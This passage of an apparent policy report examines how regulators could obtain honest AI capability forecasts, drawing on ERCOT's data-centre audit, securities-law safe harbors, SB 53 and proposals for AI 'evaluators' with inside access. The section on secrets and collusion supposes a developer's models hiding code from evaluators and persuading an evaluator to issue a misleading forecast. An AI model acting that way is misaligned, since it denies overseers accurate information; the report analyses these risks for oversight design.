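ERCOT split the audit into two parts. In the first, it checks whether Batch Zero projects are as advanced as their developers claim. It can ask for purchase orders, land agreements, construction contracts and agreements with future customers. Mondaq's *Texas Large Load Interconnection Update* reports that ERCOT lets developers explain any inconsistency, but removes a project from Batch Zero if its developer made a materially false statement or doesn't reply in time. Losing a place in Batch Zero could cost a developer far more than a modest fine.

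The second part is a survey of more than 250 questions about finances, ownership, power, water and effects on neighbours. It covers projects of at least 25 megawatts, and developers must attest that their answers are accurate. Ed Hirs, an energy fellow at the University of Houston, called the survey "very, very intrusive" and said it might deter some developers, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Abbott's data center audit is underway. Here's what ERCOT is asking* (2026).

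Most developers answered anyway. ERCOT had responses from 93 per cent of 465 projects by November 5, according to HPPR's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026), and from 95 per cent by early December. The pause probably explains much of the difference from the earlier survey, since developers now had to answer to get power. But a high response rate doesn't show that the answers are true, and ERCOT wasn't due to finish its report until December 10.

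ERCOT's original promise to keep individual answers confidential may also have helped. ERCOT later asked developers for permission to publish some of the answers. KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reported that only six projects had indicated they were willing by December 3. An ERCOT executive thought developers were partly worried about revealing exact locations, so ERCOT offered to publish only the county.

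The audit delayed honest developers. ERCOT had planned to start the Batch Zero study by September 2 and finish it in April 2027, but it postponed the study for everyone, including companies that already had land, customers and money. Checking documents as they arrive would be much less disruptive than stopping the whole queue once nobody trusts it.

### Deposits and duplicate plans in AI

A deposit could help an AI regulator if submitting a plan entitles the developer to something scarce. Suppose a government testing centre reserves six weeks of staff time for a model that a company says will finish training in June. If the company would lose a deposit by cancelling late, it has less reason to book testers for a training run it will probably never start.

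Deposits don't prevent understatement, though, and an AI developer that wants to avoid extra duties will understate its compute. Texas has less of this problem because a data centre that asks for 300 megawatts and needs 500 will run short of power. A regulator could discourage understatement by charging developers for exceeding their declared compute as well as for leaving some of it unused.

Suppose a company pays $1 million for every 10^25 FLOP that it declares and does not use, and $3 million for every 10^25 FLOP that it uses above the declared amount. Declaring one more unit is worthwhile if the company has more than a one-in-four chance of needing it, so it should declare the amount it has a 75 per cent chance of not exceeding. Officials could then interpret the figure that way. The charges would have to be much larger if the declared amount also determined whether the company had to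 spend $50 million on extra security. The company could also avoid a charge by cutting the run short or wasting compute, so the scheme is more useful for collecting companies' plans than for testing their honesty.

The duty to disclose duplicates could apply to planned compute with few changes. A developer might reserve chips from three cloud companies for a single run, and officials who added up the reservations would expect three large models instead of one. Based on Texas's definition, officials could ask, "Is there another planned run that would lead you to change, delay or cancel this one?" The answer should cover plans abroad, because a company can move a training run to another country. As in Texas, officials could also ask for purchase orders and contracts to support the plan, in addition to checking power use.

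### Why a payment matrix doesn't suit capability forecasts

Ofgem's matrix needs an outcome that both sides can measure. Spending can be measured in pounds, although accountants may argue about which costs to count. A model's score depends on the test version, the software around the model and the treatment of cheating, so the company and the regulator could disagree about which row of the matrix applies. Training compute is a better candidate because a company's logs can show how much it used.

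The matrix also needs money that the regulator controls. Ofgem already decides how much network companies can collect from their customers, so it can raise or lower that amount as a reward or penalty. No AI regulator sets developers' revenue, so a regulator using the matrix for AI would have to pay rewards out of public funds or charge companies for inaccurate forecasts, including honest ones.

The charges would have to be very large if safeguards depended on the forecast. Suppose a developer believes its model has a 20 per cent chance of crossing a threshold and can save $50 million by reporting 9 per cent. Under the squared score, the false report worsens its average score by only 0.11², or 0.0121. To cancel out the saving, the regulator would have to charge about $4.1 billion per point. A developer that honestly and correctly reported 20 per cent would then owe about $2.6 billion if its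 model crossed the threshold.

Ofgem's slides list three situations in which it may be unwise to rely only on allowances fixed in advance: when the past is a poor guide to the future, when costs are outside a company's control, and when the regulator can't verify them independently. Forecasts of dangerous capabilities often have the first and third problems, and to some extent the second. Ofgem responded by making more use of rules that adjust an allowance as events unfold, for example by reopening it when the need for a project becomes clear. The equivalent for AI would be to test a model during training and adjust its safeguards to the results.

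## Securities-law protection for forecasts as a model

Publicly traded US companies often make forecasts that turn out wrong. Ofgem adjusted companies' payments according to how far their forecasts missed, but US securities law mostly does not penalize honest misses. It protects a company that believed its forecast and had reasonable grounds for it. A more generous 1995 law also protects a company that gave investors a proper warning. Similar protection might make AI developers more willing to share capability forecasts. It would also let officials judge a forecast by what the developer knew at the time, without waiting years for enough outcomes to score.

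### Rule 175

For decades the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) kept projections out of companies' official filings because it feared that investors would trust them too much. It changed this policy in the 1970s and adopted Rule 175 in 1979. The rule (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024) treats a forward-looking statement as fraudulent only if someone shows that the company made it "without a reasonable basis" or "other than in good faith".

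A company's forecast has to be made in good faith and have a reasonable basis. If its founder sincerely predicts sales of $500 million on a hunch, the forecast has no reasonable basis. If its analysts' model supports $500 million but its managers privately expect $300 million, a forecast of $500 million isn't in good faith. Whoever accuses the company has to prove that the forecast failed one of these standards.

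The rule covers forecasts in documents filed with the SEC, including the registration statement a company files before it first sells shares to the public. Its narrow definition of a forward-looking statement includes projections of revenue, earnings, capital spending and other financial items, management's plans and objectives, and the assumptions behind them. A developer's forecast that it will spend $50 billion on data centres would qualify. A forecast that its next model will solve 60 per cent of a set of cybersecurity problems would probably qualify only if it was an assumption behind, say, a sales projection.

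### The 1995 Act

Companies complained that Rule 175 didn't stop shareholders from suing whenever a forecast failed and the share price fell. Congress responded with the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, which offers two main routes to protection. Under the text in the U.S. Code, a company is not liable for a forward-looking statement if either of the following is true:

- The company identified the statement as forward-looking and accompanied it with "meaningful cautionary statements" about important factors that could make the results materially different.
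- The investors who sued fail to prove that an executive officer made or approved the statement with actual knowledge that it was false or misleading.

The Act also protects statements too unimportant to matter to investors. The Act's second route is much easier for a company to satisfy than Rule 175. A careless forecast with no reasonable basis can lose protection under Rule 175, but under the second route investors have to prove that an executive actually knew the forecast was false or misleading.

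The Act covers only companies that already file regular reports with the SEC, and people acting for them. It excludes issuers of penny stocks and companies that have broken certain securities laws in the previous three years. It also excludes forecasts in formal financial statements and statements made in connection with an initial public offering (IPO), a tender offer for another company's shares, or an offering by a partnership or limited liability company.

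The Act's protection applies only in private lawsuits, which is its most important limit as a model. The SEC can still sue a company over a statement that shareholders can't sue over, and prosecutors can still bring criminal charges. Congress wanted to discourage weak suits by investors and their lawyers.

A company not covered by the Act may have a defence under the "bespeaks caution" doctrine, which judges developed. It holds that a specific enough warning can stop a forecast from being misleading. Venable's *Forward-Looking Statements* (2024) notes that the details vary between courts but that both public and private companies can use the doctrine.

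### When a warning protects a lie

The Act joins the two routes with the word "or". Read literally, this means a company can knowingly publish a false forecast and escape a private suit if the warning next to it is good enough. In *Harris v. Ivax* (1999), the Eleventh Circuit federal appeals court said that a company's state of mind is irrelevant if it gave a meaningful warning. Horwich examined this question at length in *Cleaning the Murky Safe Harbor for Forward-Looking Statements* and also concluded that a company that knows its forecast is false can still use the warning route.

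A reasonable argument for this result is that an investor who reads a specific warning can discount the forecast, and a court can compare the warning with the forecast early in a case, without a long inquiry into what executives were thinking. But the argument holds only if the warning contains information investors can use. A warning that "our models may not perform as expected" is too general to help them, because it would be true of any AI company in any year.

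Courts have therefore looked for ways to reject empty warnings. In *Asher v. Baxter* (2004), the Seventh Circuit refused to dismiss a suit against a medical company because the court couldn't yet tell whether the company had warned of the main risks it faced when it made its forecasts. Some lawyers feared that companies would face expensive document searches in every case and would stop forecasting. About two years later, a lawyer at Paul, Weiss wrote that these fears had not come true.

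In *Slayton v. American Express* (2010), the Second Circuit considered a warning to investors about possible losses on risky bonds. American Express had kept much the same wording after it learned that the losses were getting worse, and the court found the warning too vague to be meaningful. It still ruled for the company because the investors had not adequately alleged that executives knew their forecast was false.

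Lawyers respond to this uncertainty by adding more warnings. *Litigation Risk and Voluntary Disclosure* (2007) found that companies at greater risk of being sued included more cautionary language, updated it more from year to year and made it easier to read. This is some evidence that the warnings are not just boilerplate. But companies added warnings when their risk rose and did not remove them when it fell, so the text tends to get longer. In February 2026 the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, called companies' risk sections "disclosure written by lawyers for lawyers", according to Foley's *SEC Chair Paul Atkins Pushes Risk Factor Reform* (2026). He said legal teams compile long lists of generic hazards to secure protection for forecasts.

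### Did the Act lead to more or better forecasts?

In the best-known study of the Act's effects, *The Impact of Securities Litigation Reform on the Disclosure of Forward-Looking Information*, Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson (2001) examined 523 makers of computer hardware, software and drugs. After the Act passed, more of these companies issued forecasts of earnings or sales, and the average number of forecasts rose. The increase was larger among companies at greater risk of a lawsuit, as one would expect if the Act caused it.

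Johnson and colleagues found no significant change in the size or direction of the forecasts' errors. They checked direction because companies that no longer feared lawsuits might have become too optimistic. The result is evidence against the worry that legal protection would lead to many careless forecasts, though it doesn't prove that the Act had no effect on accuracy.

Protection may not work the same way for AI developers. The companies in the study chose whether to forecast, so those with little idea of next year's sales could stay silent, whereas a mandate would also cover developers that forecast poorly. Investors also learn within months whether a sales forecast was right, and a manager who keeps missing loses credibility, but few people would find out that a confidential forecast of a model's danger was wrong. And if every developer has to forecast, protection would have to make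 forecasts more precise and candid to be useful, since it couldn't increase their number, and the study did not measure precision or candor.

However, the later study *Private Litigation Costs and Voluntary Disclosure* (2019), by Naughton, Rusticus and colleagues, found that foreign companies with shares listed in the United States made fewer voluntary forecasts after a Supreme Court decision made them harder to sue. One explanation is that companies often publish bad news early so that investors can't later accuse them of hiding it. If this is right, legal protection encourages optimistic forecasts more than it encourages the warnings that an AI regulator most wants.

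The Act also seems to have improved the quality of lawsuits. *Do the Merits Matter More?* (Pritchard, Johnson and Nelson, 2007) found that accusations of insider trading were related to executives' actual share sales only after the Act. Signs of trouble in a company's accounts also began to predict how a suit would end. However, unusual share sales by insiders had predicted outcomes before the Act and no longer did. The paper still concluded that the Act had discouraged frivolous suits. An AI regulator would gain less from this, because investors can't sue over a confidential forecast they have never seen.

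The Act doesn't protect projections made in an IPO, and Rose, in *SPAC Mergers, IPOs, and the PSLRA's Safe Harbor*, finds it unsurprising that companies going public this way don't share them. Companies that went public by merging with a SPAC, a listed shell company, commonly did publish projections, and many of these were far too optimistic. In 2024 the SEC removed the Act's protection from these mergers. The comparison is imperfect because a merger gives a company other reasons to publish projections, but it suggests that protection can lead companies to publish bad forecasts as well as good ones.

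### Protection for forecasts that a company must make

The 1995 Act mostly covers voluntary forecasts. But the SEC has twice used its power under the Act to write a safe harbor for estimates it required, and those two safe harbors are closer models for a capability-forecasting mandate than the Act itself.

Item 305 of the SEC's Regulation S-K dates from 1997 and requires larger public companies to estimate how much they could lose from changes in interest rates, exchange rates and prices. One permitted method is to state a loss that the company has only a given chance of exceeding. For example, a bank might report a 5 per cent chance of losing more than $20 million on any one day. The SEC treats such estimates as forward-looking statements, but not the facts behind them, such as the terms of the bank's contracts.

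Item 305 also deals with boilerplate warnings. A company satisfies the Act's warning requirement for the numerical estimates by complying fully with the item, which means describing its method, its main assumptions and the limits of the estimate. That description is much more useful than a list of everything that might go wrong. For a capability forecast, a developer would similarly disclose the scores of the smaller models, the curve fitted to them and the range of compute over which it had tested the curve.

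Forecasts of market risk are far easier to score than forecasts of dangerous capabilities. If a bank estimates the daily loss it has a 5 per cent chance of exceeding, its losses should exceed that figure on about 12 or 13 of the 250 trading days in a year. A bank that exceeded it on 40 days would clearly have a bad model. An AI developer that trains two frontier models a year gives officials far less evidence for judging its forecasts.

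The second case was the climate disclosure rule that the SEC adopted in March 2024. Its safe harbor covered companies' plans for moving to a low-carbon economy, analyses of climate scenarios, internal carbon prices, and targets and goals. According to Faegre Drinker's *SEC Issues Final Climate Disclosure Rules for Public Companies*, the safe harbor extended to IPOs and other cases that the 1995 Act excludes. This makes sense for a mandate, because it would be unfair to require a company to make a forecast and then deny it protection because of how it was raising money.

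The climate safe harbor did not cover historical facts. Cravath's *A Deeper Dive into the SEC’s Landmark Climate Disclosure Rules* advised companies not to rely on it too much. A statement such as "We will cut emissions by 40 per cent by 2035, and have already cut them by 15" mixes a goal with a fact, and only the goal would have been protected. The same distinction would suit AI filings. A developer should have some protection when it predicts that its next model will score 60 per cent, but none when it falsely reports that its last model scored 45.

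The rule also required a company to describe scenario analysis only if the company used it. This spared companies the cost of new analysis, but it gave a company that feared the results a reason not to do any. A capability-forecasting rule limited to existing estimates would have the same weakness.

The climate safe harbor was never tested in practice. The SEC suspended the rule in April 2024 while opponents challenged it in court, and it never took effect, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *SEC Climate Rescission* (2026). The SEC later stopped defending the rule. In September 2025 the Eighth Circuit put the case on hold until the agency either reconsidered the rule or defended it again, according to Venable's *SEC Proposes to Rescind Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026). The SEC proposed in May 2026 to withdraw the entire rule, including the safe harbor,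 and published the proposal in the Federal Register on June 3 as *Rescission of Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026).

### AI developers that sell shares to the public

The 1995 Act does not protect forecasts made in an initial public offering, so it does not cover the description of a highly capable future system in Anthropic's October prospectus. Anthropic would have to rely on the bespeaks caution doctrine or Rule 175, and it isn't obvious that Rule 175 covers a description of a future model's abilities. If Anthropic made the same statement in an annual report a year after going public, the Act could apply.

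This may help explain why the prospectus gives no date. A company with less legal protection has more reason to be vague, whatever its researchers believe. Officials who compare a developer's confidential forecast with its statements to investors should therefore expect its later reports to be more useful than its prospectus.

However, those later reports may become shorter and less frequent. In May 2026 the SEC proposed letting public companies replace their three quarterly reports with a single half-yearly one, according to A&O Shearman's *The SEC’s Public Company Agenda* (2026). Companies could then choose whether to file the quarterly report that ARI used as its model for filings on automated research. Another proposal would exempt large, newly public companies from many of the strongest disclosure rules for up to five years. Bloomberg Tax's *SEC Floats Reducing Issuer Disclosures in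 Push for More IPOs* (2026) named SpaceX, which also develops the Grok models, as a company that could benefit.

The SEC has been slower to change the rules on liability. Corporate Compliance Insights reported that Atkins floated a new safe harbor for companies that leave out the effects of widely publicized events likely to affect most companies. That might shorten the lists of generic risks, but it wouldn't cover a danger specific to one developer's next model. He also asked for ideas, due by July 27, 2026, on reforming IPOs (Gunderson Dettmer's *SEC Chair Announces IPO Modernization Initiative* (2026)). A&O Shearman wrote that, as of November 23, the SEC had not proposed meaningful litigation reform.

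### A 10 per cent forecast and a 60 per cent memo

Applying these rules to capability forecasts is an analogy. ARI borrows the form of securities reports for reports on automation that has already happened, but its blueprint has no safe harbor for predictions.

Suppose a listed developer is about to train its next model. Its evaluation team writes in a memo that the model has a 60 per cent chance of crossing the company's biological-weapons threshold. A week later, the chief executive signs a report that lists the chance as 10 per cent.

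The two figures alone don't prove that anyone lied. The chief executive may have believed the memo and reported a lower figure to avoid extra safeguards. She may never have seen the memo. Or she may have read it and honestly disagreed, perhaps because the team assumed a run of 10^27 FLOP and the company has since cut the run to 3 × 10^26. The table shows the likely result under each rule, assuming the rule covers the forecast.

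| Rule | She believed the memo | She never saw it | She honestly disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 Act, in a suit by investors | Protected if the warning was meaningful, at least in some courts | Protected | Protected |
| Rule 175 | Not protected | Depends on the basis for 10 per cent | Protected if her reasons were sound |
| California's SB 53 | Violation | Violation if 10 per cent was unreasonable | No violation if her reasons were sound |
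| ARI's terms | Penalty | No penalty for the false figure | No penalty |
| Federal false-statements law | Crime | Probably no crime | No crime |

Investors could sue only over a forecast they had seen, so suppose the 10 per cent also appeared in the company's annual report. The model then crosses the threshold, the company delays releasing it, and the share price falls. To claim protection under the 1995 Act, the company would first have to persuade the court that a statement about biological weapons was a "forward-looking statement", for example because it was an assumption behind a sales forecast. The SEC could remove this doubt, since the Act lets it add other kinds of projection by rule.

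If the report warned that "dangerous capabilities could delay our next model", a court following *Ivax* might dismiss the suit even if the chief executive knew that the 10 per cent figure was false. The investors would reply that the warning was misleading because it described as merely possible something the company's own experts thought likely. If they won that point, they would still have to prove what the chief executive knew. The memo would be their best evidence, but the Act generally stops them from demanding documents while the court considers a motion to dismiss, so they might need an employee to tell them that the memo existed.

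Under Rule 175, the memo matters even if the chief executive never read it. If the 10 per cent came from a curve that the evaluation team had since replaced, it would be hard to call the forecast's basis reasonable. The rule therefore removes the incentive, created by the 1995 Act, to keep bad news from executives. But it probably wouldn't cover the forecast as written, because a probability of crossing a safety threshold is not a financial projection or a plan.

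California's SB 53 is the closest thing to an existing rule on dishonest statements about AI risk. It bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or how they manage that risk. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances, a standard very close to Rule 175's. A violation can cost a large developer up to $1 million (Kodama and Chen, 2026, *Frontier AI safety regulations*).

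The company could argue that the law doesn't cover its forecast, because SB 53 defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 FLOP, and this model has not been trained yet. California might answer that the report misled people about how the company manages risk, but the law would be clearer if it mentioned planned models.

SB 53 also makes the state more likely to learn of the memo. Kodama and Chen explain that California-based employees are protected from retaliation if they reasonably believe they are reporting a breach of the law, such as a false statement about catastrophic risk. The memo's author could therefore take it to the authorities.

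Applied to forecasts, ARI's liability terms would expose the company to penalties for a knowingly false statement if its chief executive believed the memo. If she had never seen the memo, the company could file a corrected forecast of 60 per cent when it discovered the mistake and rely on ARI's protection for errors corrected in good faith. That protection would give companies a good reason to keep checking their filings after they send them.

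ARI's terms are more lenient than Rule 175 towards careless forecasts because they do not require a reasonable basis. A company that never asked its evaluation team for an estimate could file a forecast of 10 per cent without being penalized for it. ARI would let officials tighten a developer's reporting duties after an examination, which might be a sensible response to a careless forecast. The duty to keep records would also make destroying the memo riskier.

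The federal false-statements law, 18 U.S.C. 1001, makes it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to knowingly and wilfully make a materially false statement in a matter within the federal government's jurisdiction. The law would cover a report to the Commerce Department, but not one sent only to California.

A company that writes "we estimate the chance at 10 per cent" is stating what it believes today. That statement is false if the company believes something else at the time, but not just because events turn out differently. Prosecutors would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the person who made the statement knew it was false. A careful lawyer could make this almost impossible by writing "one of our methods gives 10 per cent" instead, which might be literally true.

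Officials could close this gap by asking for the highest and lowest estimates that any team has produced in the past six months, with the reasons for choosing between them, instead of a single estimate. An answer that left out the 60 per cent would then be a false statement of fact. The honest chief executive who disagreed with the memo could report both figures and explain the smaller training run.

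### What an AI rule could borrow

Rule 175's two standards, good faith and a reasonable basis, are the most useful part of the securities-law approach. An official can determine what a developer believed and what evidence it had before the AI model exists. This avoids some of the difficulty of scoring probabilities, since a 10 per cent forecast can be honest or dishonest whether or not the model later crosses the threshold. However, the inquiry depends on records, so the rule would also need to require developers to make a forecast and keep the work behind it.

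The 1995 Act's cautionary route, which protects forecasts accompanied by warnings, would be a poor choice for AI capability forecasts. Investors can respond to a warning by paying less for the shares, but "actual capabilities may differ" is of little use to an official deciding how much security a model needs. Item 305's approach is better because the company earns protection by explaining its method.

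Deciding whom to protect developers against is harder. The 1995 Act limits private suits but leaves the regulator free to act. ARI does roughly the reverse. Under its terms, the regulator would never penalize a developer solely for a truthful disclosure, but the developer would get no immunity or safe harbor under state law. Suppose the company honestly files a forecast of 60 per cent, trains the model with weak security, and a thief steals the model and uses it to harm people. The victims could still sue, and if they obtained the filing, they could use it to show that the company knew of the danger.

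If a company's forecast could be used against it in court, its lawyers would prefer a lower figure. Yet full immunity would be worse, because a company could forecast a disaster, do nothing about it and be safer from lawsuits than one that had never made a forecast. A compromise would protect the company from claims that its forecast was wrong, but not from claims that its precautions were inadequate. The lawyers would still have some reason to prefer a low forecast, but the company could reduce its legal risk more directly by improving its security.

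Penalties would also have to reflect what a company can gain by lying. If a forecast above 10 per cent requires a company to spend $50 million on extra security, one that falsely reports a lower figure would still be $49 million better off after a $1 million fine, even if it were certain to be caught. If the chance of being caught were one in five, the fine would have to exceed $250 million to make lying unprofitable. Federal criminal law allows fines of up to twice the gain, or $100 million here, but only after a conviction. The risk of prison may deter executives more than any of these fines.

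The 1995 Act does not require companies to update a forecast. This is tolerable for investors, who will see the next earnings report within months, but it could be dangerous when an AI model is in training. A developer might honestly file a forecast of 10 per cent in April, then learn from an early version of the model in May that 60 per cent is more realistic. An AI rule should protect the April forecast but require the company to report the new one before training continues, so that officials can still insist on better security.

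## Forecasts made by outsiders with inside access

A developer that writes its own forecast can pick a convenient figure and defend it later. Officials could instead have outsiders make the forecast after reading the company's records or questioning its staff. The developer would no longer choose the figure, although it would still control much of the evidence.

### AI systems that read a developer's files

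The most ambitious version would have AI make the forecasts. Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, proposes that a government agency or its contractor build several forecasting systems from frontier models. These "evaluators" could read, but not change, every frontier developer's code, training runs and research notes. Each would independently estimate the chance of specified dangerous events within one, three, six and 12 months if the developer carried on with its plans. A high enough chance would trigger regulation, most naturally a pause in development. Abaluck proposes using forecasts because a rule triggered only after a model shows a dangerous capability may take effect too late.

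Each forecast has to fix five things in advance. Abaluck illustrates them with a hypothetical future model, GPT-7:

| Component | Example |
|---|---|
| Condition | OpenAI gives outside software general access to GPT-7 before June 1, 2028, without enhanced biosecurity safeguards |
| Outcome and severity | An AI-assisted biological incident kills at least 1 million people |
| Deadline | June 1, 2029 |
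| Scope | Human deaths anywhere in the world |
| The model's causal role | The incident would not have happened without access to GPT-7, or that access contributed substantially |

If OpenAI adds the safeguards, the forecast's condition isn't met and the forecast no longer applies. GPT-7's causal role would be the hardest part to settle, because attackers might have used it alongside two other models and a textbook. The same model could also deserve different probabilities depending on its release date, because a release in January 2028 would leave 17 months for a disaster before the deadline and a release in late May only 12.

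Because officials can't wait for disasters to find out whether the evaluators forecast well, Abaluck would test them on events that happen often, such as release dates, the benchmark scores of unreleased models, minor security incidents and changes in a company's valuation after a release. Another test could build on an Anthropic experiment in which Claude Mythos Preview sped up the training of a small neural network about 52 times, compared with four times for a skilled person. The evaluators could forecast the speed-up that later models would achieve on larger networks. To pass, they would have to beat public forecasts, expert forecasters and prediction markets on the same questions.

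These tests would show whether inside access helps, but success on them may not carry over to disasters. A system can forecast a company's release dates by reading its calendar, without the knowledge of biology it might need to forecast a disaster. The disaster forecasts themselves would take too long to check. Suppose the evaluators give each of five developers a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster each year. If they are right and the risks are independent, the chance of ten years without a disaster is about 61 per cent. If the true risk is three times as high, that chance is still about 22 per cent, so ten years without a disaster would be only weak evidence that the forecasts were right. A forecast that triggers a pause also prevents the release it was about, so nobody would learn whether the most alarming forecasts were correct.

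A pause would end once the forecast chance of disaster had fallen and stayed down for a fixed period. The forecast would have to assume that work resumes, since a project may look safe only because it is paused. Suppose a 3 per cent chance triggers a pause and the evaluators put the chance at 4 per cent. The company stops, human auditors inspect its work, and it improves its security. If the evaluators then estimate that restarting would carry a 1 per cent risk, and the estimate stays there for 30 days, the company can resume. Abaluck does not specify how long the period should be or how far the chance must fall. If none of the company's changes lowers the forecast, the pause continues indefinitely.

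### How well AI systems forecast

Abaluck's evidence comes from ForecastBench, where AI systems and people give probabilities for future events. Forecasts are scored by their squared distance from the outcome, so lower is better. In his analysis, the best models did about as well as the median public forecaster but still worse than superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record.

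In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets.

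However, the superforecasters had last taken part in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* criticizes the comparison for this reason. Good Judgment employs superforecasters and has an interest in the result, but the Institute accepts that the extrapolation grows less reliable with time. The Institute planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

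A criticism that matters more for Abaluck's proposal is that ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price on market questions. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that by August 11, 442 of the forecasters with enough results had scored worse than that price, and none had clearly beaten it after allowing for the number of forecasters tested. An evaluator estimating the chance that an unreleased model will help to build a weapon would usually have no such price to start from.

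The scoring method also tests forecasts of rare events poorly. If the true chance of a disaster is 1 per cent, a forecaster who says 5 per cent has an average score only 0.0016 worse than one who says 1 per cent. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports a much larger gap, 0.02, between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters. An evaluator could therefore do very well on ForecastBench and still overstate the chance of a disaster fivefold, which might be enough to stop a company's work by mistake.

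No forecaster in ForecastBench had inside information, so its results can't show how well AI would use a developer's files. An investigation of the Hugging Face attack provides weak evidence, because the three outside researchers had so much OpenAI material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The agents were reconstructing past events rather than forecasting, and better models may make fewer mistakes. But an evaluator would have to do similar reading before giving a sensible probability.

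### Secrets, concealment and collusion

An evaluator built on Anthropic's Claude would need to read OpenAI's code, and OpenAI would worry that Anthropic could learn from that code. Abaluck proposes running the evaluators in highly secure environments with no outgoing network connection. Only the probabilities and sealed explanations for the regulator would leave the environment. This is a reasonable design, but it would put one company's code and another's model in the same place, so both companies would have to trust whoever ran the environment.

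Developers and outside testers have some experience keeping secrets during testing. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot by AVERI, an AI auditing institute, with Google DeepMind, whose staff write that Google could not see the evaluator's test prompts. That protects the evaluator's secrets from the developer, but Abaluck's scheme would also have to protect the developer's much larger collection of secrets from everyone else.

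A developer might also withhold files. Abaluck proposes heavy civil penalties, the loss of permission to train or release models, and criminal liability for wilful concealment, with audits to check that the evaluators receive complete records. Audits would work fairly well for training logs, since auditors should be able to spot gaps by comparing the logs with electricity and chip records. But audits couldn't recover estimates that staff had avoided writing down.

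The developer's own models might hide code from the evaluators. Abaluck thinks officials probably can't prevent this entirely and suggests that evaluators account for it in their forecasts. That would be hard to do well, because evaluators would have to estimate the danger of code they had no evidence of.

He also worries that a developer's model could persuade an evaluator to give a misleading forecast, perhaps by offering it something in return. As precautions, he suggests using evaluators built on several companies' models, keeping their identities from the developers, and responding harshly to any communication between the models. But only a few companies make models that are good enough, so a developer could often guess which ones officials were using. Models trained on similar data may also make the same mistakes without colluding, and officials might mistake their agreement for confirmation.

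### Choosing the trigger

Abaluck thinks a more than 10 per cent chance of human extinction within a year would require immediate action. He leaves the choice of lower triggers to later work, noting that even a modest risk of extinction could justify a shutdown.

Whether the trigger is reached would also depend on how officials combine several risks. Abaluck suggests that the headline figure might be the largest single risk. If four independent disasters each had a 2 per cent chance, that figure would be 2 per cent and would not reach a 5 per cent trigger, even though the chance of at least one disaster would be almost 8 per cent.

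Even an accurate forecast doesn't show that a pause would help. Suppose the chance of a biological disaster is 3 per cent if a company releases its model and 2.8 per cent if it doesn't, because a rival already sells one nearly as capable. Pausing the release would reduce the risk by only 0.2 percentage points. Abaluck accepts that this comparison is more relevant than the forecast alone, but the comparison depends heavily on what regulators would do.

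### Interviewing staff

Officials could get much of the information AI evaluators would look for by asking the people who build the models. In 2024 Wasil and co-authors proposed structured interviews with AI companies' staff, in which an interviewer asks each person prepared questions.

Suppose officials ask ten employees for the chance that the next model will cross the company's biological threshold. Eight say about 10 per cent, and the two who work on biology say 60. The company could file a single figure of 10 or 20 per cent without mentioning the disagreement, but an interviewer could ask those two what they had seen. Interviews can also reveal expectations that nobody has put in writing.

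Governments have already paid for one-off work of this kind. Britain's AI Security Institute funded Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, which explored why researchers' predictions differ. A report commissioned by the US government found significant safety concerns among workers at leading AI companies, according to *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024).

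Quick numerical answers from staff deserve much less trust than their explanations. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic employees estimated in informal polls that the newest internal model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR, which was investigating the company's progress, treated this as very weak evidence and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The two figures measure different things, since people can work faster on their own tasks without the whole company speeding up as much. METR (2026) had also criticized a survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report, partly because of its sample size and framing.

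### Internal prediction markets

Employees might forecast more carefully if they could win or lose money. In an internal prediction market, they could trade a contract that pays $1 if the next model solves at least 60 per cent of a fixed test. A price of 35 cents would suggest a chance of about 35 per cent. An employee who thought the official forecast was too low could buy the contract without arguing with a manager. Abaluck suggests that developers give employees money that they must trade with, because prices are unreliable when few people trade. The AI evaluators could then use the prices as evidence.

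Prediction markets among a developer's employees would suit questions about benchmark scores and release dates, which settle within months. Few employees would care about a small payment after an attack that killed a million people, so the markets would be poorly suited to forecasting disasters. Employees' other interests could also distort prices. An employee with $500 to trade and $2 million of company shares has little reason to push up the price of a contract on "the model crosses the biological threshold" if officials would respond by delaying the model. Some traders could influence the result, for example by delaying a release they had bet against.

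A company that disliked the forecasts from its internal prediction market could close the market or keep awkward questions off it. A regulator relying on the prices would therefore need the power to choose some of the questions. No frontier developer appears to share internal market prices with a regulator.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI committed in September 2026 to giving independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. Anthropic has gone further in carrying out this commitment. In October it gave six METR staff office space, company hardware and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly object to a redaction. METR still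 has no access to the design of the models. This could matter for a forecast, because a more efficient design may be why a company expects a big improvement from a training run of ordinary size.

Other evaluators at Anthropic have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, needs the company's approval to publish. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture has a joint business group with Anthropic, and that Anthropic will pay for Accenture's evaluation work. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

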